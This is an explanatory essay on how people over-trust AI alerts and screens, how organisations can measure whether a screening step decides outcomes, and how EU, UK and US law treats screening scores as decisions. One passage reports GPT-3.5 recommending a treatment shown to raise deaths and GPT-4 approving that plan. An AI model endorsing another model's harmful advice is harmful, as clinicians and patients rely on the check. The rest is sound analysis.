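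Clinicians treating patients have done better. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and overrode it in the rest. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Radiologists in the MASAI breast-screening trial also overrode most of the highest-risk flags.

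### Whether alerts prevent more errors than they cause

Defenders of alerts can reply that these failures matter less than the mistakes a good system prevents. The results of the prescribing experiment support them on missed dangers. If the software catches a share $s$ of the dangerous prescriptions, and doctors behave as the students did, the share that gets through is

$$0.083\,s + 0.778\,(1 - s)$$

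With $s = 0.9$, 15% of dangerous prescriptions get through, compared with 49% without alerts. Any system that catches more than about 41% of them would reduce the number that get through, even though doctors would become worse at catching the ones it misses.

False alerts are the larger problem. If doctors left out safe medicines as often as the students did, 98 false alerts would cause about 56 more patients to miss a medicine they needed. The table compares this system with a stricter version that catches 80% of dangerous prescriptions and gives no alert for 98% of safe ones.

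| Per 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of them dangerous | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 16 |
| False alerts | 98 | 20 |
| Dangerous prescriptions without an alert | 2 | 4 |
| Dangerous prescriptions that get through (about 10 with no alerts) | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Extra safe medicines left out | 56 | 11 |

The stricter system lets slightly more dangers through but avoids most of the harm from false alerts. The two rows can't be added, since prescribing a potentially lethal medicine is worse than most omissions. The estimate also assumes that doctors trust every alert as much as the students did, but half the alerts the students saw were correct. Doctors who know that five alerts in six are false would leave out fewer safe medicines, but they would probably override more of the true alerts.

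Trials of AI that marks suspicious areas during an examination give stronger evidence of benefit. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of software that alerts doctors to growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Among 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the gain in the first trial came from small growths. Neither trial measured how many people later developed or died of bowel cancer. A false alert is a minor problem here, because the doctor can check the marked spot straight away.

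The benefit could shrink if doctors lose the skill of looking for themselves. Sánchez describes one study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began to use AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so some other change between them may explain the drop. If doctors did lose skill, it would not matter much while the software works, but it would make each failure or missed alert more harmful.

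Some alert systems are also much worse than those in the trials. In an independent test, a sepsis model that hospitals were already using gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Sánchez, hospitals had not noticed in routine use that the model's risk estimates had become unreliable. An average across trials therefore can't show whether a particular system does more good than harm on a particular ward.

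### Wrong advice from language models

Advice from an LLM can cause both kinds of error, by recommending a harmful treatment or by failing to mention a danger in a doctor's plan. Schwartz and colleagues produced an example of each in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and a fungal infection of the brain's lining. It recommended starting HIV drugs as soon as possible, although a randomised trial had found that starting them early in such patients increases deaths. When they asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, GPT-4 approved it.

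Both models are long out of date, so that mistake is weak evidence about current ones. But a second AI that checks the first works like any other alert system. Its approval reassures the doctor, who is then unlikely to look for a danger that neither model mentioned.

The recent trials that gave physicians and trainee radiologists misleading AI advice mostly tested commission errors, and there is less evidence on omission errors. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which readers became less accurate when the AI missed a cancer, but says the evidence of harm in general comes from single studies or designs with serious limits.

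In the physicians' trial and the prescribing experiment, as in the mammogram experiment, the AI was set up to be wrong far more often than a good system would be, so it is hard to use their results to predict what happens with an AI that is wrong once in 100 cases. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate automation made people worse at noticing its failures.

More accurate AI can leave fewer errors uncaught even when doctors catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors miss 40% of its mistakes, so 4% of cases end in an uncaught error. If a better system is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors miss 90% of its mistakes, only 0.9% of cases do. The danger is greater when the system performs worse than its record suggests, for example because a hospital starts using it on a different kind of patient. Doctors who have stopped checking would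 then miss most of the new errors.

### Remedies for false and missing alerts

The simplest remedy is to show fewer alerts, which could help doctors stop more dangerous prescriptions even if the software misses more of them. In the example above, the original setting gives 18 true alerts among 116, and the stricter one gives 16 among 36. If doctors acted on 60% of true alerts under the original setting and 90% under the stricter one, they would stop about 11 dangerous prescriptions under the first and 14 under the second. The stricter setting stops more if the share of true alerts that doctors act on rises by more than an eighth. The student experiments didn't vary the number of alerts, so they can't show how much attention improves when there are fewer.

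Software could also state how likely each alert is to be correct. A doctor who saw "about 15% of alerts like this are right" would have reason to check the drug reference before deciding whether to cancel the prescription. But a number may not outweigh the visual effect of a warning. The veterinary radiologists had a confidence figure for every AI finding, yet they were much more likely to report findings just above the threshold for a red triangle than those just below it.

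Skitka tested other remedies on 144 students, who did the same flight task with an imperfect aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" with each instruction from the aid. Separately, some students learned that they could check the aid, some that they must check it, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Only the last kind of training reduced commission errors. Students who had it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who knew that they must check and 3.84 for those who knew only that they could. Nothing reduced omission errors. This may be because an instruction from the aid reminds people of their training, and without one they have no cue to check anything. The prompt to verify appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it couldn't have helped with events that the aid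 missed.

Adding a second person didn't help either, but this was not a strong test, because the researchers had the second student do a sheet of 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A colleague whose only job was to look for missed events might have caught more. A reviewer who has other work and sees the same screen is probably not much of a safeguard.

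Checking also doesn't guarantee that people will notice the mistake. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information that contradicted it. A log of which files a manager opened wouldn't show whether she had compared them with the alert.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the main analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a company can't produce the same result by writing accountability into its policy.

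Pilots in that study also tended to remember seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. An investigator who asks a doctor why she trusted an alert might therefore hear about a symptom the patient never had. Companies that depend on staff to report false alerts face a similar problem, because staff may believe that the evidence supported the software.

Another remedy is to make people complete more of the checklist by hand. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared the two electronic versions in the NASA simulator and pointed to a possible drawback of a checklist that monitors everything the crew does. The manual version required pilots to touch every item, which should keep them more involved. But Segal reports the wrong shutdowns only for the eight electronic crews combined, so we can't tell whether the manual version was safer. The observer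 rated the crews using the manual version below those using the automatic one.

Manufacturers went ahead with electronic checklists anyway. Boorman (2001) describes the one that Boeing developed for the 777, which regulators certified in 1996. Its designers aimed to prevent the errors that crews make with paper checklists without introducing new kinds of error. They changed the design several times in the three years after it entered service, using what they learned from airlines.

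Touching an item shows only that a pilot touched it, just as a tick in a box shows only that a manager ticked it. A hiring system could instead require the manager to type in each finalist's licence expiry date from the original document. She would then have to open the file even when the software had raised no alert and she would otherwise have had no reason to look. Checking all 100 people on the shortlist this way would use up much of the time the software saves, but checking the three she plans to interview would take a few minutes.

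## Measuring whether a screening step settles the outcome

Typing in a licence date shows that the manager opened a file, but not that her judgement affected who got the job. To find out whether it did, the company has to ask what would have happened to the same applicants if the AI output had been different.

### Ruling out, ruling in and shifting the odds

Take one outcome, such as an invitation to interview. Let $p_1$ be the chance that an applicant gets it when the AI output is favourable, and $p_0$ the chance that the same applicant gets it when the output is unfavourable. A screening step can then have three kinds of influence:

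- It can rule a case out alone if $p_0 = 0$. When the manager never opens the 900 files that the software holds back, nothing in those files can earn an interview.
- It can rule a case in alone if $p_1 = 1$. This would happen if the software booked interviews for its top 20 applicants without asking her.
- It only shifts the odds if the two chances differ but both lie between 0 and 1. A good match score beside a file might raise the chance of an interview from 30% to 40%.

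A screen can settle a case without changing its result. In the hiring example, the screen can rule out all 900 people, but the manager would have turned most of them down herself, and only 15 were strong. The 900 is the relevant count for a rejected applicant who asks whether software decided her case, while a company that wants to know what it loses by screening should look at the 15.

Whether a screening step settles the outcome also depends on which outcome is measured. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), an unfinished working paper, describes a trial in which a large company automatically interviewed some of the software engineers its algorithm had approved. The algorithm guaranteed these applicants an interview but could only change their odds of getting a job, because interviewers made their own decisions without knowing about the algorithm. It couldn't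 rule anyone out, because applicants it didn't approve went to human screeners as before.

You can't tell from a diagram of the process whether a screening step settles the outcome. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in each decision from one who watches a running system and can step in. A manager who must click "accept" on every rejection is a necessary link, but $p_0$ is zero if she always clicks. A supervisor who isn't involved in most cases but examines some of them closely may have more influence.

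### What an override rate leaves open

Suppose an AI system recommends rejecting 800 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer overturns 8 of those recommendations. Her override rate for rejections is 1%. If $w$ is the share of the AI's rejections that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those errors that she catches, and she never overturns a correct rejection, the rate is $w \times c$. Very different values give the same result:

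| Wrong rejections among the 800 | Share she catches | Overturned | Wrong rejections that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1%) | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 80 (10%) | 10% | 8 | 72 |
| 200 (25%) | 4% | 8 | 192 |

The company sees 8 overturned rejections in all three cases, so the rate can't show which one it is in.

An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous. In *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, a review of research on pelvic fractures, ChatGPT proposed excluding 77 studies after reading their abstracts, and the one human reviewer confirmed all 77. When a careful check of $n$ cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which is 4% here. That limit holds only if the reviewer would have caught every error; otherwise, the true rate could be higher.

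A high override rate doesn't prove good checking either. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses three language models to find weak biomedical research proposals before they go to expert reviewers. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people then check each flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports a hidden trial in 2022, during which every proposal went through ordinary review regardless of the models' output. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the checkers overrode 30 of those flags, a rate of 26%.

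None of those 30 proposals reached the final interviews. About 80 proposals usually do, so four or five out of 30 average ones would have. The models were probably right about most of the 30. The checkers overturned a quarter of the AI's rejections, but both agreed to drop a flagged proposal that went on to win funding. Its subject was unlike those of projects that usually succeed, and a model trained on past scores is likely to undervalue such proposals.

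A reviewer can't override a hard filter's rejections because she never sees them. The manager with 1,000 applicants therefore overturns none of the 900 rejections. She hires one of the 100 people on the shortlist, and if the company counted the other 99 as disagreements with the software, it could report that she overrode 99% of its recommendations. Override rates for rejections and approvals should always be reported separately.

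### Showing one of two scores at random

Algorithmic sensitivity measures how far decisions move with the AI output, so it doesn't depend on anyone recording an override. Lee and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AS} = E[Y(\text{higher score}) - Y(\text{lower score})]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if it isn't, and $E$ is the average over cases. If 40% of decisions are favourable when reviewers see the higher score and 30% are favourable when they see the lower score for the same people, algorithmic sensitivity is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

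When the two outputs are "pass" and "fail", sensitivity is the average of $p_1 - p_0$, and a small value can be misleading. If a filter rejects some people and passes the rest to a stage where 5% succeed, its sensitivity is 0.05. That is half the figure in the example above, even though the filter rules people out on its own and the score does not. An organisation should report $p_1$ and $p_0$ as well as the difference.

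Each applicant gets only one decision, so nobody can observe both values of $Y$ for the same person. The admissions trial therefore randomly chose which of two models' scores to show the officer. The models were equally accurate, so the trial did not knowingly harm anyone. If one model gave Asha 8 out of 10 and the other gave her 6, a coin toss would decide which score the officer saw. Across thousands of applicants whose two scores differ, the difference in admission rates between those shown with their higher score and those shown with their lower score estimates the sensitivity.

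Applicants who get the same score from both models can't contribute to the estimate, but they provide a check. The coin toss changes nothing for them, so their admission rates should be the same whichever model supplied the score. In the admissions trial, the rates differed by 0.34 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can disadvantage individuals, since some applicants went before the officers with the less favourable of two defensible scores.

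The method tests displayed scores. It also tests order to some extent if people sort their files by score, and a company could apply the same idea to wording by showing one of two equally accurate summaries. It has three blind spots:

- Filters. If both models would reject the same 850 of the 1,000 applicants before anyone sees them, the coin toss makes no difference to those 850.
- The effect of having a score at all, because everyone in the trial had one.
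- Small effects in small samples. If 30% of decisions are normally favourable, a study needs about 700 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, but about 17,000 to detect a 2-point effect. Only cases on which the models disagree count towards these totals.

The third problem affected the admissions trial, which found no detectable effect but couldn't rule out an effect of about one percentage point. Most employers have far fewer applicants than the trial did. The two models also disagreed most often about applicants in the middle of the range, so the test provides less evidence about applicants whom both models rated very high or very low.

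### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Many systems already contain something close to an experiment. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) writes the rule behind them as

$$Z = 1\{r(X) > c\}$$

where $X$ is what the system knows about a case, $r(X)$ is its score and $c$ is a fixed threshold. $Z$ is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. An applicant with 60.1 is much like one with 59.9, so if the cutoff is 60, a sudden difference in what happens to them is probably the effect of crossing it. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

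Suppose the cutoff is 60, and 500 applicants score just above it and 500 just below. If 30 of the upper group get an interview and none of the lower group do, then near the cutoff $p_1$ is 6% and $p_0$ is about zero, and the screen is ruling people out. If 10 of the lower group also get an interview, the manager is overriding the screen for some applicants. If 30 in each group get an interview, the cutoff has no effect.

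The method works for filters and alerts, and for scores with a label or colour that changes at a fixed point, like the red triangles in the study of veterinary radiologists. It doesn't work for a plain score, because 59 and 61 differ only by two points. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this difficulty with tools that inform decisions without dictating them. It adds that caseworkers may also act on information that never enters the records, which makes it hard to separate the caseworkers' influence from the tool's.

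Stanford Hospital calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, the hospital sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert asking them to meet and work through a checklist. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) compared about 950 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65. The alert reduced the share who needed a rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1, but it included zero when the researchers widened the comparison to more than nine points on either side. They detected no effect on deaths.

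Gallo and colleagues also looked for a jump at a score of 65 among patients whose scores the hospital had calculated but not shown to staff. They found no significant jump, which suggests that the drop came from the alert. The study evaluated the score, the alert, the meeting and the checklist together, so it can't show whether a simple message to the nurse would have worked as well.

In *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Hait (2026) mathematically analyses a further problem, which arises when patients are scored repeatedly. Suppose a patient scores 66 in the morning and triggers the alert. Without it, she would have reached 75 by evening, but the nurses act and her score never rises above 66. An analyst who uses each patient's highest score then compares her with patients who peaked at 64 and never had an alert. She was on course to become much sicker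 than they were, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

In one of Hait's examples, the alert lowers some patients' later scores and raises others', and a treatment that cuts risk by four percentage points seems to increase it by one. Restricting the comparison to patients closer to the cutoff doesn't remove the error. Using each patient's first score can remove it if early and late alerts work equally well. Gallo and colleagues had considered the problem and expected any bias to hide some of the benefit. They also found little delay between patients' first score of 65 and their highest. Hait shows that the bias can go in either direction, but doesn't assess any published study.

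Employers who score each application once avoid this problem. They would have a similar one if applicants who narrowly failed an online test could retake it, because the most persistent would then appear above the cutoff.

A cutoff comparison also gives no information about applicants who score far from the cutoff. If the software gives an excellent applicant a 20 because her career is unusual, comparing applicants who scored 59 with those who scored 61 won't reveal the mistake.

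### Sending rejected cases to reviewers who don't know

The most direct way to find mistakes far below the cutoff is to give some rejected cases a normal review. This tests filters, and it can also test for missing alerts if reviewers examine cases the software did not flag.

Cowgill's trial did this for people whom human screeners had rejected. Of about 40,000 applicants, the algorithm approved about 800 whom it gave at least a 10% chance of a job offer. A random draw gave half of these an automatic interview and sent the other half to human screeners, who didn't know the algorithm's view. About 50% of the second half got an interview, compared with about 80% of the first, and the rest of the first half had mostly withdrawn. The difference comes from people whom the screeners would have turned away. Their pass rate is

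$$\frac{\text{passes with automatic interviews} - \text{passes with ordinary screening}}{\text{interviews with automatic interviews} - \text{interviews with ordinary screening}}$$

With 400 people in each half, the difference is about 320 − 200 = 120 extra interviews. Cowgill reports that 37% of the people in these extra interviews passed, or about 44 of the 120. The interviewers couldn't have marked them down for being rejects, because the company's records made it look as though a human screener had chosen them.

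An employer can test an AI filter by interviewing a random sample of the people it rejected. The sample has to be large. If the employer interviews 100 of 900 rejected applicants and finds none suitable, as many as about 3% of the 900, or 27 people, could still be suitable. Interviewing 300 without finding one would lower that limit to about 1%, or nine people.

The reviewers should also see rejected and accepted cases mixed together, without knowing which are which. The checkers at "la Caixa" knew that the AI had flagged most of the proposals they saw, and some worried that this would prevent a neutral reading. The foundation replied that hiding the flags would force the checkers to review every proposal in full, which was the work it wanted to save. That objection is reasonable for everyday use but doesn't apply to an occasional audit. In *LLM-Assisted Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence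 in Brazilian Public Health*, people judged a subset of research paper titles this way, without seeing the model's verdicts.

Planting cases with known answers is a check that takes less work. The pelvic fracture review confirmed that ChatGPT had passed every "sentinel", a study chosen in advance as one that belonged in the review. It also rechecked only 27 of the 304 titles that ChatGPT proposed to exclude, choosing those with the most relevant terms. An employer could run the original applications of its best current staff through its screen, with their names removed. If the screen rejects them, it has a problem, but even if it passes them, it may still reject good applicants who don't resemble those staff.

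The hidden trial at "la Caixa" gave a fuller measure than a sample could, because all 116 flagged proposals had an ordinary review. If the foundation had followed the AI and the checkers, it would have dropped 86 proposals, one of which won funding. About 5% of proposals usually succeed, so dropping 86 at random would have lost about four successful ones. When the foundation put the system into use in 2023, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, the checkers restored 35, and the other 63 never reached peer review. Nobody can now say how many of those 63 would have won funding, which is why it is best to measure a filter before it takes effect.

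UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced in September 2026 that it would compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with its own decisions on them. This has no downside for applicants, but it measures agreement with earlier decisions, which were not necessarily right. At "la Caixa", proposals in the 2020 final round moved an average of 3.8 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews. The comparison also can't show how staff would respond to the AI's view, since they decided without it.

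### Running the process with and without the AI step

A randomised trial that gives some cases the AI step and others the ordinary process can test all five mechanisms, but it usually measures their combined effect. Researchers can isolate one mechanism by changing only that part of the process. Aka and colleagues ran hiring trials of both kinds. In one, they varied only whether recruiters could see the AI interview report. In the other, they added the interview to the application process, so people dropping out also affected the result.

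Cowgill's trial included such a comparison for recommendations. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's recommendation agreed with it on 60% of the applicants who hadn't withdrawn. Screeners who knew it had recommended an interview agreed on 85%, although nobody had told them how it worked or how accurate it was. The second group may have agreed more often because disagreeing would have achieved little, since the applicants were going to be interviewed anyway. Deferring was also sensible here, because adding the screeners' own ratings to the algorithm's score didn't improve predictions of who would pass.

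*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of a trial can change how people decide. For example, a recruiter who sees AI reports on half of her candidates may begin to judge the others by the same standards, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. Aka and colleagues kept each recruiter in the same group, which prevents this spillover. But if a trial has few recruiters, differences between them may then look like an effect of the AI.

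Average results can also hide how much the AI step decides. Suppose an employer fills 35 interview places with the software and 35 without it, from the same applicants, and the two groups do equally well. If only ten people are in both groups, the software has settled the outcome for 50 people, 25 selected only with it and 25 only without it, while average quality stayed the same. This difference would show up in the two lists of names but not in the pass rates.

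### What an organisation needs to record

Most of these tests are impossible if a company keeps only the final decision and the name of the person who signed it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers correct the AI, how long they spend and what training they have, alongside a close reading of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. To find out whether the AI step settles outcomes, an organisation would need to record:

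- the AI output for every case, including those that no person saw, with the model version, the cutoff and the case's place in the list
- what the reviewer had on screen, which files she opened and for how long
- her own judgement before she saw the AI's, at least for a random sample of cases
- her final decision and reasons, with changes to rejections and changes to approvals counted separately
- the results of blind reviews of randomly chosen rejected cases
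- any random choice the system made, such as which of two scores it displayed
- what happened to each case at later stages, so that the organisation can compare people just above and just below the cutoff

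## When laws and company rules treat screening as a decision

An employer with complete records could estimate how much its screen changed each applicant's chances, but most legal disputes start with an argument about whether the facts fit the wording of a rule. That wording matters most to the 900 applicants whose files the manager never opened. In the EU, for instance, they have a right to human review of the rejection only if it was an automated decision.

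### When a credit score counts as a decision

The leading European case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method and told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

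The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, the law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

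In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The judges concluded that the score, and not just the lender's refusal, significantly affected OQ. They relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. Calculating a score is therefore already a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

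The "almost all cases" finding covers only low scores. It would still hold if a bank refused half the applicants with good scores, so a step that can only rule people out may count as a decision. The finding also doesn't establish how often the score changed the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 low scorers, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because it can see their unpaid debts. The score then changed the result for eight people. The judges did not ask for that number, so their test is easier for an applicant to meet than the standard used in experiments that measure whether a screening step is decisive.

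Their other reason was a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it wouldn't have to answer her because it wouldn't have made the decision. The judges therefore declined to treat the score as merely a "preparatory act". Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

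In the hiring example, suppose an outside vendor scores the 1,000 applicants and the manager opens no files below the cut-off. Every low score leads to rejection, so the vendor has made 900 automated decisions. The 100 shortlisted applicants are harder to classify. If the manager reads every file and often prefers the person ranked 60th to the one ranked fifth, the score does not play a determining role. If she always invites the top five, it probably does. The court set no percentage that separates these two cases. An employer that runs its own software cannot attribute the decisions to a vendor, and the GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision.

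Verfassungsblog welcomes the ruling but criticises how it works in practice. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that uses it as the only criterion, but not at a bank that weighs it with other factors. A credit agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it can't yet know how every client, including landlords, employers and insurers, will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. Verfassungsblog points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however clients use the scores.

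A recruitment vendor could reduce the problem by writing permitted uses into its contracts, or by logging whether clients open low-scoring files. But a vendor that prefers not to know whether they do has little reason to keep such logs.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the judges held that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her rights. Under this ruling, a rejected job applicant could learn, for example, that two more years' experience would have put her on the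 shortlist.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception. Its draft kept the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the question of when a score counts as a decision would remain.

### The same applicants under other rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and those who supply or use it must meet duties such as human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts software that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. But the exemption never applies to software that profiles people, which under the GDPR's definition includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A program that converts 1,000 résumés into one format could therefore qualify, but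 one that scores them could not, even if the manager read every file.

This approach avoids Verfassungsblog's objection because the category depends on the software's purpose, which a vendor knows before selling it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for such systems to December 2027.

Britain, which is no longer bound by EU rulings like the one on SCHUFA, rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office treats a manager's quick rejections of red-rated candidates as automated. The British test focuses on what the person did, whereas the EU court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score. The two tests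 could give different answers for a loan officer who reads every file carefully but still nearly always follows the score.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's 2023 rules, that phrase applies only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

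Oddly, the weighting test can cover an employer that gives the AI score less weight than an employer it doesn't cover. If one employer gives the score 45% of the weight and an interview 55%, the law doesn't apply on this ground, because the interview outweighs the score. If another gives the score 20% and eight other criteria 10% each, the law applies, because the score outweighs each of the others. An employer that cuts 1,000 applicants to 100 on the score alone is covered under either weighting.

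The law requires an annual bias audit and a notice to applicants. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that the notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but that the rules don't require the employer to provide one. An applicant the software wrongly rejects may therefore have no way to get a person to read her file.

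California has two sets of rules with different thresholds. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Its privacy regulations, which bind employers from January 2027, apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the privacy rules, a manager counts as a human decision-maker only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who accepts 100 recommendations in a minute would fail this test.

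Colorado's legislators passed a law with another definition in 2024, then postponed it the next year before it took effect. The definition covered an AI output that assists in making an important decision and is capable of altering the result. The second condition is close to a test of whether a different output would change the applicant's chances. Unlike the SCHUFA ruling, the definition could cover a score that only raises those chances from 30% to 40%.

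The table applies existing rules to the manager's 1,000 applicants, assuming that software alone chose the 100 and that she then read all 100 files with the scores beside them.

| Rule | What brings screening within it | The 900 she never sees | The 100 she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | The output plays a determining role | Covered | Covered only if she nearly always follows the scores |
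| UK data protection law | No meaningful human involvement | Covered | Not covered if she really weighs each file |
| EU AI Act (duties from December 2027) | Software profiles applicants | Covered | Covered |
| New York City | The output is the only factor, the heaviest one, or overrules the rest | Covered | Covered only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrules her |
| California civil rights regulations | Software makes or helps with the decision | Covered | Covered |
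| California privacy regulations (from January 2027) | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered | Not covered if she meets the three conditions |

All six rules cover the 900, at least when no person reviews them, so a company gains little by calling its screen decision support. The rules differ on whether they cover the 100, and on the consequences of being covered. The GDPR prohibits the practice unless an exception applies, while New York City allows it with an audit and a notice.

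### Whether a vendor is answerable for its screen

In the United States, the dispute over who makes a screening decision has reached court in a case against Workday. Employers use Workday's software to advertise jobs, collect applications and manage hiring. Reuters called the case the first broad challenge to the algorithms used in such screening, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

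Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday starting in 2017 and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal laws restrict hiring practices that have a disparate impact, meaning they put a protected group at a significant disadvantage even if nobody intends it. These laws apply to employers and employment agencies, which was a problem for Mobley because Workday described itself as a software vendor.

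In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday could be an agent of its customers. The statutes at issue define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A company becomes an agent in this sense when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, and the judge thought a rejection sent in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had decided.

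Lin distinguished this from ordinary software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the choice. The hiring example falls between ordinary software and an agent. If the company tells the software to reject anyone without a professional licence, the vendor resembles the spreadsheet's maker. If the vendor's model determines which résumés look like a good match, the vendor looks more like an agent. Models like those from pymetrics, which learn from employees the client picked, have some features of each.

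The judge was also concerned about a gap in liability. At the hearing she asked about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. The EU court's reasoning was similar, but its concern was who would have to explain a score.

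Mobley lost on other points. Lin rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens people who have already found a job to apply for and does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but left open the possibility of reviving them if evidence of intent turned up later.

In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40, who could then opt in to a joint age-discrimination case. Workday objected that it gave no recommendations, since its system could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. The court replied that taking part in a decision is a broader idea than automatic rejection. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job advert and reports the match to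 the employer as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant marked "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

For the purposes of the case, an applicant has been denied a recommendation if three things are true:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

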